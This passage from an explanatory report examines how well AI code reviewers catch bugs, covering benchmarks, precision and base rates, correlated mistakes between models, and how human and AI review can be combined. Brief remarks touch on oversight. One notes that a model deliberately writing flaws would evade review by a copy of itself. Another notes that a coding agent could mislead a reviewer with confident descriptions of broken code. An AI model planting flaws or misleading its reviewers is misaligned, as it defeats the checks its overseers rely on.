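| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 80% | 64% | 42% |

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs across both kinds, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Some of that improvement comes from longer lists of findings. When only each model's top finding is counted, the catch rate rose from 36% to 42%. A review by Opus 5 took about 10 minutes and cost about $3.

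We also don't know how many of the other findings were real. Opus 5 reported about six per review, but the benchmark identifies only one bug in each pull request. The rest could be bugs that nobody had noticed, minor complaints or false alarms. The benchmark therefore measures recall but not precision.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure depends largely on how they built the benchmark. Half of its bugs are ones that people caught before merge. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half, which people had missed, and this adds 32.1 percentage points. A team whose human reviewers catch much less than half of its bugs would catch a smaller share with the same AI reviewer. The calculation also leaves out bugs nobody has found yet.

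The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 pull requests from two large private codebases at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains a fifth of the drop. The models may also have been trained on some of the open-source projects, including the later bug fixes, but can't have been trained on the private code. Recall on a company's own code is therefore likely to be lower than the public results suggest.

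#### Why other benchmarks give lower scores

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 known bugs from popular Python projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. Even the best caught only about a third of the bugs. The best systems used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, and criticised and revised their own first drafts.

The low score seems to come mainly from using older or smaller models and from the kind of bug, since all of these bugs had reached the merged code. GPT-5 mini caught 33.7% of them, and in the study by Yang and colleagues it caught 33.4% of the bugs that escaped review. The agents worked differently in the two studies, so the close match is partly luck, but the results don't really conflict.

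Pereira and colleagues also tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. Their AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but the tool caught only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that relied on developers' opinions of the comments could therefore be satisfied with a reviewer that misses most serious bugs.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tests AI reviewers on issues that human reviewers raised on real pull requests. Agents including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review identified about 40% of them. The score measures how far the agents agree with the human reviewers, so an agent gets no credit for finding a bug they overlooked and loses marks for leaving out an unimportant comment they made.

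### Which bugs AI reviewers find and miss

AI reviewers are best at catching serious bugs that are visible in the diff. Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of bug type, severity and change size. The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff. An agent that caught half of the bugs requiring knowledge from outside the diff would catch about 72% of otherwise similar visible bugs. The odds were also 1.9 times as high for severe bugs as for minor ones. Similarly, Pereira and colleagues' best systems caught nearly half of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

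Agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds of catching a new bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a new feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent focuses more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. Bugs that make software awkward to use were harder to catch than those that make it work incorrectly.

People were better than agents at catching code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. People also ask questions to understand the code, which AI reviewers rarely do. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues classified, 31% of human comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Over 95% of AI comments reported a defect or suggested an improvement. An AI reviewer that doesn't ask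 what a change is for may not notice when the change does the wrong thing.

#### Finding the right file but missing the bug

AI reviewers usually open the right file. Across the models that Yang and colleagues studied, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. In most of the runs where the agent missed the bug, it had opened the file containing it.

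Running the code would settle some of these cases, but agents spent only 8% of their steps running anything and about 75% reading and searching. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often. In one review, it installed development tools and built a small test that proved a required file was missing from the finished program.

Agents also sometimes treated what the author had written as correct. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour, but the code didn't implement it. Every model accepted the faulty code. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 took the faulty line as the correct pattern and checked the rest of the file against it. A coding agent could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way by writing confident descriptions of code that doesn't work.

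### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Linux kernel developers have been arguing publicly about Sashiko, an AI reviewer that examines patches proposed on the kernel's mailing lists. LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system* quotes results from Roman Gushchin, who announced the system in 2026. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs that developers had since fixed. That rate falls between those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on escaped bugs in the Microsoft-led study.

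Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, so the result shows that Sashiko can find many bugs that the kernel's current process lets through. Sashiko's developers suggest that it is therefore already above human level in some sense, but the set includes only bugs that people missed, so people would score zero on it however good they were. Sashiko would likewise score zero on a set made up only of bugs that people caught and it missed.

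Sashiko's false-alarm rate is less certain. Its developers estimate it at no more than 20%, based on limited manual checks, and say most of those cases are debatable. They also warn that the tool can report different bugs when it reviews the same patch twice.

Andrew Morton, who merges patches for the kernel's memory-management code, wants to make Sashiko's reviews a mandatory part of that work. Lorenzo Stoakes asked him to wait because the tool was still too noisy, according to LWN. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) recounts that Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs, and Stoakes replied that the rate was per review, not per comment.

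The share of reviews that find a real bug can be much higher than the share of comments that are correct. Suppose Sashiko writes 100 reviews with three comments each, and 60 of the reviews identify at least one real bug. If each of those 60 has exactly one correct comment, 60 of the 300 comments are correct, or 20%. If all three comments in each are correct, the total is 180, or 60%. Maintainers have to check every comment, so the rate per comment determines their workload.

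### Rejecting correct code

Some models reject correct code surprisingly often when they can't run it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to judge each solution against the task description alone. Jin and Chen asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

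The table shows the results for two of the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

| What the model had to give | GPT-4o: correct code rejected | GPT-4o: buggy code accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct code rejected | Claude Sonnet 4.5: buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 26.2% | 2.4% | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 0% | 34.1% | 1.2% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% | 36.0% | 0.6% |

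Having to explain their judgments made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to reject code, rather than more accurate. GPT-4o went from missing a few bugs to missing none, but it rejected almost three times as much correct code. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less, and the two smaller open models behaved erratically.

In nearly half of the 4,190 wrong rejections that came with an explanation, the stated reason was faulty logic, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model applied a requirement that wasn't in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A developer would have to work through the supposed bug to discover that it didn't exist.

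These rates probably overstate the problem for current reviewers. GPT-4o is an old model, and a reviewer that can run code can test a suspected bug before reporting it. Jin and Chen propose such a check, which runs both the original code and the model's proposed fix against tests. The models also had to answer yes or no, whereas a deployed reviewer can leave out a doubtful finding. Rejecting the official solution may also be reasonable where the task description is ambiguous.

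### Why better code makes a reviewer noisier

A reviewer's false alarms matter more as the code it reviews improves. With the made-up numbers used earlier to illustrate OpenAI's rule, a comment was worth posting only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of being correct. Even a correct comment may not be worth posting if it is trivial, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance by giving the reviewer written instructions.

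The chance that a finding is correct depends on how many defects the code contains as well as on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer flags 70% of defective changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 changes.

| | One change in ten is defective | One change in fifty is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes | 100 | 20 |
| Defective changes flagged | 70 | 14 |
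| Sound changes | 900 | 980 |
| Sound changes flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 70 of 160 (44%) | 14 of 112 (12.5%) |
| Defective changes among those not flagged | 30 of 840 (3.6%) | 6 of 888 (0.7%) |

In general, if *b* is the share of changes that are defective, *r* the reviewer's recall and *f* the share of sound changes it wrongly flags,

precision = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

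The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but when the code improves, the share of its warnings that are right falls from 44% to 12.5%, well below the one-in-three threshold. To get back to 44% with the better code, the reviewer would have to wrongly flag only 1.8% of sound changes instead of 10%.

Developers who find that seven out of eight warnings are wrong may stop reading them, and then the reviewer's recall makes no difference. A clean review also becomes more reassuring, because only 0.7% of the unflagged changes are defective. Most of that reassurance comes from the better code, since only 2% of the changes would be defective even without a reviewer.

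In practice, the reviewer's false-alarm rate and recall would probably change too. Cleaner code may contain less that looks suspicious, which would reduce false alarms. But a better code-writing model may leave mostly subtle bugs, which would lower recall. OpenAI's token-budget study provides some evidence of this.

Benchmarks can hide the base-rate effect because they usually contain far more bugs than ordinary code. Half of the solutions Jin and Chen used were buggy. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict on HumanEval, it flagged 97.6% of the buggy solutions and 26.2% of the correct ones, so 79% of its warnings were right. At the same rates, only 29% of its warnings would have been right if one solution in ten had been buggy, and 7% if one in fifty had been.

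### Searches of existing code

AI has also found many flaws in software already in use. Anthropic writes that the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now fixing vulnerabilities fast enough.

Discoveries on this scale show that AI can detect serious flaws that earlier reviews and audits missed. But recall, the share of all vulnerabilities that the AI found, can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many the software contained. Finding 10,000 would be 80% recall if there were 12,500 vulnerabilities, but 1% if there were a million.

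A search like this also differs from reviewing a pull request. It can cover code built up over many years, and every vulnerability it finds is a success, however many it misses. A pre-merge reviewer examines one change, usually within minutes, and has to catch whatever is wrong with it, including faults no attacker could use, such as a miscalculated invoice. Much of the software Glasswing searched presumably predates coding agents, so its flaws may not resemble the ones agents introduce.

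## When writer and reviewer make the same mistakes

Most of the recall figures for AI reviewers come from code that people wrote. When AI also writes the code, the reviewer may miss the writer's mistakes because both learned from similar data or misread the same instruction.

Many teams accept this risk. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate AI reviewer, so it benefits if people worry about self-review. The figure also doesn't show whether the agents reviewed their work in a new session or with a different model.

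Most respondents' teams don't depend on AI alone, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 22% said their organisations track escaped defects, so the rest have no defect count to show how well self-review works for them.

### Two meanings of independence

Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. In code review, we can ask whether the mistakes of a writer and a reviewer, or of two reviewers, are independent.

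A reviewer is independent of a writer if it is as likely to find that writer's defects as equally difficult defects in anyone else's code. If a model finds 60% of the defects in other models' code but only 45% of equally difficult ones in its own, its mistakes as a writer carry over into its reviewing. In OpenAI's token-budget experiment, the reviewer found a smaller share of known issues in Codex's code than in human code, which fits this pattern but has other possible explanations.

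Two reviewers are independent if one is no more likely to miss a defect when the other has missed it. Reviewers can be independent of each other without being independent of the writer, and vice versa. For example, if GPT writes the code and Claude and Gemini review it, each reviewer might be no more likely to miss GPT's mistakes than another writer's, but both might still miss the same ones.

### The cost of shared misses

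Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the shares of defects that two reviewers miss. If their misses are independent, both miss a share of *q*₁*q*₂. In general, both miss

*q*₁*q*₂ + φ√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same defects, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. The square root measures how much the reviewers' results vary from one defect to the next. Multiplying it by φ gives the difference between the probability of a joint miss and what that probability would be if the misses were independent.

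The table shows what happens to 100 defects when each reviewer misses 40% of them.

| φ | Defects that both miss | Defects that only the second reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 |

For the invented team that doubled its output, 15.8 defects escaped combined review, assuming that people's misses were independent of the AI reviewer's. If the misses were correlated with a φ of 0.3, about 18.2 would escape. Since 20 escaped AI review alone, adding people would catch about 1.8 more defects instead of 4.2.

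The formula doesn't help with a writer and a reviewer, because every defect in the code is one the writer failed to avoid. The writer's miss rate is therefore 1, and the φ term is always zero. Any mistakes the two share show up as a higher miss rate for the reviewer.

Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose 50 of the 100 defects are easy and 50 are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, they both miss an average of 0.5 easy defects and 24.5 hard ones. That makes 25 escaped defects instead of 16, and a φ of about 0.38. Replacing either model wouldn't reduce this part of the correlation.

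Adding a reviewer that makes different mistakes doesn't help much if it misses too many defects. Suppose there are 100 defects and the first reviewer misses 40% of them. If the team adds a second session of the same model, with the same miss rate and a correlation (φ) of 0.5 between the two reviewers' misses, 28 defects escape both. If it instead adds a weaker model that misses 60% but has a φ of 0.2 with the first, 29 escape. A stronger model that misses 20% would leave about 18, even with a φ of 0.5.

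### Ways to make a reviewer more independent

A team can change several things about a reviewer, and each change leaves something in common.

| What the team changes | What the reviewer may still share |
|---|---|
| Context: the reviewer starts a new session, without the conversation that produced the code | The model's training and habits |
| Instructions: the reviewer looks for particular faults, or assumes the code is wrong | The model's training and habits |
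| Model: a different one reviews the code | Overlapping training data and an ambiguous task description |
| Evidence: the reviewer runs the code | A wrong idea of what the code should do |
| Kind of reviewer: a person examines the code | The same misleading description, and the AI's opinion if the person reads it first |

Unlike the other changes, running the code can produce evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgment, such as a crash. But if the reviewer misreads the requirement in the same way as the writer, it will run the code and approve output that matches the misreading.

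If a model ever wrote a flaw on purpose, a second copy of that model would be a poor safeguard.

### Programmers who failed together

The classic warning against assuming independence comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification. The system runs all of them and uses the answer most of them give. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

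In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Once each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference version.

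Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the common failures that Knight and Leveson had examined all included programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180.

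Knight and Leveson suggested that parts of the problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which had already gone through corrections in an earlier experiment. They also suggested that compilers and tests might catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. That would make code review less effective, because the defects that reach a reviewer would be mostly the kind the reviewer would also have made.

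Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original experiment, they had studied one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

### The same experiment with coding agents

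In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 AI models, run through five coding tools, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Monperrus also wrote the case against human review in *The End of Code Review*. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. On 429 of the million main tests, more than one of these 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 tests expected if the programs failed independently.

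The programs had to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, found in many of the faulty programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program gives the wrong answer.

Using a different tool didn't prevent this. When both programs in a pair had failed at least one test, they failed exactly the same tests in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same published discussions of it, which could make their mistakes more alike than they would be on a new problem.

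Even with these shared failures, combining programs helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 tests, while majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio 419 times. Voting corrects a fault that only one of the three programs has, but not one that two of them share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a broader test with 12 models and 224 contest-style programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 71.8% did.

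Majority votes among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When one model had written all three programs, the figure was 27%.

Nogueira and colleagues also varied the prompt, asking for a solution directly, for step-by-step reasoning, or for an unconventional approach. The prompt made almost no difference to how often programs failed together, while the model mattered much more. Telling a reviewer to be sceptical may still raise its recall, but this result gives little reason to expect the reviewer to find a different set of defects.

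The models' ability also mattered. Trios of programs from a single model gained less from voting than mixed trios, but they were slightly more reliable overall (92% against 90%), probably because the stronger models wrote more of the programs that passed the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model trios.

All three experiments measured mistakes made while writing code, not while reviewing it. A reviewer reading the finished code might notice a mistake it would have made itself, as people often do with their own essays. The results therefore give reason to suspect that reviewers miss the same mistakes, but they don't measure how many.

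### How alike different models are

If two models from different companies make much the same mistakes, cross-model review has little advantage over same-model review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are individually accurate and when they share a developer or basic architecture. Its main analysis used multiple-choice questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

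If the same holds for code, a second leading model will add less as a reviewer as the leading models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in their sample, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. But most of their models were small or old, and the models wrote programs that had to pass many tests instead of picking one answer from a list. The two results don't settle how much the mistakes of today's best models overlap when they review code.

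Evidence also suggests that different models make different mistakes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) classified errors in 86,726 AI-written programs from seven models in four languages, and found that the types of error varied strongly between models. But all of these programs had failed to compile or had crashed, and a team can catch many such errors by compiling and running the code. Two models whose programs crash for different reasons may still misunderstand a requirement in the same way.

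### Whether models favour their own code

A reviewer could also be too generous towards its own work. A model that gives its own code higher marks than other models' code isn't necessarily biased, because its code may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to earlier measurements and proposes comparing each mark with a trusted judgement of the same work.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) applies this idea to code, using test results as the trusted judgement. Suppose a model approves 80 of its own 100 programs and 70 of another model's 100, but only 60 in each group pass the tests. The model overrates its own code by 20 percentage points and the other model's by 10. The 10-point difference is self-preference, and the other 10 points are a general tendency to approve too much.

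*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of AI judges in software engineering, suggests a mechanism: a judge may favour code whose style resembles its own. Starting a new session wouldn't remove that bias, because the style is in the code, but using a model from a different family might.

This preference for its own style can affect a model's answer more easily when it is asked to choose the better of two programs than when it is asked to list bugs. Experiments in which models review both their own code and each other's come closer to showing whether the preference makes a pull-request reviewer miss more defects.

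### Claude and GPT review each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, compared Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 recent contest problems of medium or high difficulty. Each model wrote solutions alone, reviewed its own drafts and reviewed the other's, for six conditions in total. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, which counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

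| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own failing drafts, so it could recognize at least some of its own mistakes. Some of these fixes may have come from a second attempt at the problem rather than from review. GPT-5.5 spent less than half as long as Opus on its first drafts, and the experiment didn't test the model starting again without seeing the draft.

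Opus improved GPT-5.5's drafts even more, but that may be because it could solve most of the problems itself, not because a different model notices errors the writer misses. Working alone, Opus passed 91.4% of the problems, slightly more than when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, and at about half the cost per problem ($0.23 against $0.44). A reviewer that can solve a problem itself can compare the draft with its own solution or replace it, without being especially good at finding another model's mistakes.

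With Opus rather than GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the final pass rate was 8.6 points higher on Opus's own drafts and 5.2 points higher on GPT-5.5's. If models were especially bad at reviewing their own work, Opus's lead should have been smaller on its own drafts, so these results give no sign that using a different model helped in itself. They don't rule out a benefit either, because only 10 of Opus's drafts were failing before review, which left any reviewer few failures to fix and many passing drafts that it could break. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of who reviews whom from the gap in ability between the models.

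The damage that GPT-5.5 did to Opus's drafts probably overstates the risk in ordinary review. Because the reviewer had to return a program, it could replace working code with a rewrite. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct solution with one that used a different data structure and failed. A pull-request reviewer usually leaves comments that the author can reject. The result is more realistic for setups where a coding agent automatically applies the reviewer's suggestions.

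Not every fix involved finding a bug, either. In one, the testing software couldn't read the program because of formatting marks around it, and Opus only removed the marks.

#### Rubber Duck

GitHub's Copilot command-line tool includes an experimental reviewer, Rubber Duck, based on the belief that different models have different blind spots. It uses a model from another family to criticise the coding agent's plans, code and tests. GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 reviewing its work, closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. GitHub (2026) later added Claude reviewers for sessions in which a GPT model does the work.

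GitHub doesn't report a result for Sonnet with a second Sonnet as the reviewer, so the improvement could come from having any reviewer, from GPT-5.4 being better than Sonnet at these problems, or from the two models being different.

### One model twice, or two models once

Song tested how much two reviewers' findings overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works in Korean, of which ten were code, ten were technical tutorials and ten were presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Reviewers from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families examined the works in 900 sessions under ten conditions, and a program matched their findings to the planted errors.

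One review by Opus in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%). The difference is statistically significant and appears to strongly support using two models.

But GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Opus reviews combined, so much of the improvement could come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews would isolate the effect of using different models. On the 29 works for which all the sessions succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

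Cheaper models also did badly as reviewers, despite being different from the model that wrote the work. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the errors per review when it saw both the work and the original request, compared with 27% for Opus in a new session.

GPT-5.4, which again saw the original request, found slightly more of the code errors than Opus did (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). A different model can also bring its own misconceptions. In about 7% of all false alarms from GPT and Gemini, the reviewer appeared to claim that a feature or tool in the work didn't exist, which may reflect gaps in what that model had learned.

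Changing the context made less difference than changing the model. Opus did not review its work significantly better in a new session than in the session where it had produced it, and it found largely the same errors in both. Asking it to review a second time in the original session gave significantly worse results than a single review in a new one.

#### Problems with the records

Song reports that the Opus reviews came from earlier experiments and that no raw output from them survives. In one run, most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song excluded that run. The remaining Opus records are unverified. Song also excluded 14 sessions with other models that had crashed or returned unusable output, so the comparison assumes that the call to the second model works.

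The three runs of Opus in a new session found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the run that found 56. Two thirds of the reviews in that run were in English, but the matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions. The program may therefore have undercounted the errors Opus found, which would exaggerate the advantage of adding GPT-5.4.

Opus also planted the errors itself, on instruction, so the experiment can't show whether a model overlooks mistakes it makes unintentionally. The experiment is evidence about how much two reviewers overlap.

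A cleaner test would use two models that are equally good at finding bugs in a third party's code. Each would then review code with its own natural mistakes and code with the other's. If both were worse at finding their own mistakes, a difference in ability couldn't explain the result.

#### Estimating the correlation

Song's counts are detailed enough to calculate φ. In the main comparison, Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, and both missed the same 65, so φ is about 0.31. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them instead of 85. For the two Opus reviews, φ is between 0.36 and 0.49, depending on which later run is used as the second review.

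The bug benchmark by Yang and colleagues allows a similar calculation for a person and an AI reviewer. Claude Opus 5 caught 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed. If its misses had been independent of theirs, the two rates would have been the same. The observed rates correspond to a φ of about 0.17.

These values rise in the order we would expect, from a person paired with a model, to two different models, to one model used twice. The comparison is rough because the studies used different material, and Yang and colleagues chose their bugs so that half were ones people had caught. The human reviewers also worked without seeing Opus 5's findings. A person who reads the AI's comments first may look where the AI looked, and so miss more of the same bugs.

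## Dividing the work between AI and human reviewers

A team that uses both kinds of reviewer has to decide what people still read. Human reviewers could read every change, before or after seeing the AI reviewer's comments, or only the changes that look risky. They could also check only the design and purpose of each change, or read a sample after merging. These options take very different amounts of human time and let different defects through.

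### How much human time each arrangement takes

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 changes a day, and a person needs 40 minutes to read one carefully. Reading them all takes about 667 hours a day, which is full-time work for 83 people. Suppose instead that an AI reviewer examines every change and reports an average of 1.5 findings per change. If people only decide whether those findings are valid, at 5 minutes each, they need 125 hours a day, about a fifth as much time.

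All of that saving comes from people not reading the code that the AI reviewer didn't flag. If they read every change and also settle the findings, they need 792 hours, more than they did without AI. The table extends the example to other arrangements. In each one, the AI reviewer examines every change and a person settles every finding.

| What people read | Hours reading | Hours adjudicating | Total per day | How defects get through |
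|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change, after the AI's comments | 667 | 125 | 792 | People look only where the AI pointed |
| Every change, before the AI's comments | 667 | 125 | 792 | People run out of time and skim |
| The riskier half of the changes | 333 | 125 | 458 | A dangerous change looks routine |
| Design and intent, at 10 minutes per change | 167 | 125 | 292 | Faulty code follows a sound plan |
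| A sample of 50 merged changes | 33 | 125 | 158 | Most changes stay unread, and defects take effect before anyone looks |
| Only the AI's findings | 0 | 125 | 125 | The AI misses something |

If output doubles, every figure doubles except the 33 hours for the sample. If a company switched from reading everything to adjudicating findings and its output doubled every year, it would be back at 667 hours in just under two and a half years.

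The company could escape that limit only by settling findings automatically too, for instance by letting the coding agent fix whatever the AI reviewer reports. But then no person would filter out the false alarms. When GPT-5.5 was allowed to rewrite Claude Opus 4.7's contest solutions, it broke 13 of the 106 that worked. A cautious team might automatically settle only the findings that the reviewer has backed with a failing test.

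Anthropic put the average price of an AI review at $15 to $25 per pull request in March 2026, or $15,000 to $25,000 a day for 1,000 changes. If people only adjudicate, they save 542 hours a day compared with reading everything, so each hour saved costs $28 to $46. The Claude Opus 5 reviews that Yang and colleagues ran with a different system cost about $3 each. At that price, each hour saved would cost about $5.50. If people still read every change, AI review saves no time, and the fee pays only for the additional defects that the AI finds. Anthropic lets customers cap their monthly spending or choose which repositories to include, but both options reduce coverage.

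### Whether AI comments help or anchor people

Usually the AI comments first and a person reviews second. This order is attractive because the AI may find problems that a person has little chance of noticing. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) cited the race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of events, which the developer said nobody would find in three minutes of reading. The danger is that the reviewer will anchor on the AI's comments, because people tend to stay close to whatever information comes first.

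In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers write 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, ranging from duplicated code to faulty logic. The developers worked alone on a third of the reviews and started from GPT-4's comments on another third. For the rest, they started from comments that identified every planted problem and that the researchers falsely presented as automatically generated.

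Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's comments also found a median of 50%, even though the comments covered 42% on average. If they had kept all of the problems in the comments and found half of the rest, they would have reached about 71%. The developers who had the comments reported more issues (11.8 per review, against 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor.

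Some of the shortfall may instead come from people and GPT-4 both finding the easy problems. But the places where developers commented suggest anchoring. Those working alone commented on 484 different lines between them, while those who started from GPT-4's comments commented on 371, mostly near the places it had pointed out. The experiment was small, so although the estimated effect of GPT-4's comments on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them.

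Neither set of comments saved a significant amount of time. Even developers given complete and correct comments took about as long as those working alone, because they still had to check the comments against the code. So giving reviewers AI comments isn't enough to get the fivefold saving in the example, which also requires them to stop reading the rest of the code.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a person who sticks closely to a current AI reviewer's comments would catch more than these developers did. That person would still add little to what the AI found.

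In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, about half of them working developers, to accept or reject nine small code changes with advice from GPT-4o. Participants followed the advice least often when it was a bare verdict and most often, 89% of the time, when it came with reasons. They trusted GPT-4o most when it also attached detailed explanations to specific pieces of code, but they agreed with it less often than when they saw only the reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail may prompt people to question the advice.

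Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because following bad advice counts the same as following good advice. A flaw in how the researchers shuffled the tasks also left the changes unevenly paired with the three kinds of advice. Still, the result suggests that a plausible reason makes people more likely to go along with an AI reviewer, which is a problem when the reason is wrong.

Meta found that AI output can also slow reviewers down. In an experiment described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), an AI wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the author's code, and their reviews took longer. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the patches to authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

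Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. This would keep the two searches separate, as the earlier calculations for combined review assumed. But they didn't test it, and it takes as much reading as human-only review. Reviewers might also skim if they know an AI will check the code after them.

Another way to avoid anchoring is to have the author deal with the AI's findings before a reviewer sees the change. In the example, this moves the 125 hours of adjudication from reviewers to authors.

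### Sending only risky changes to people

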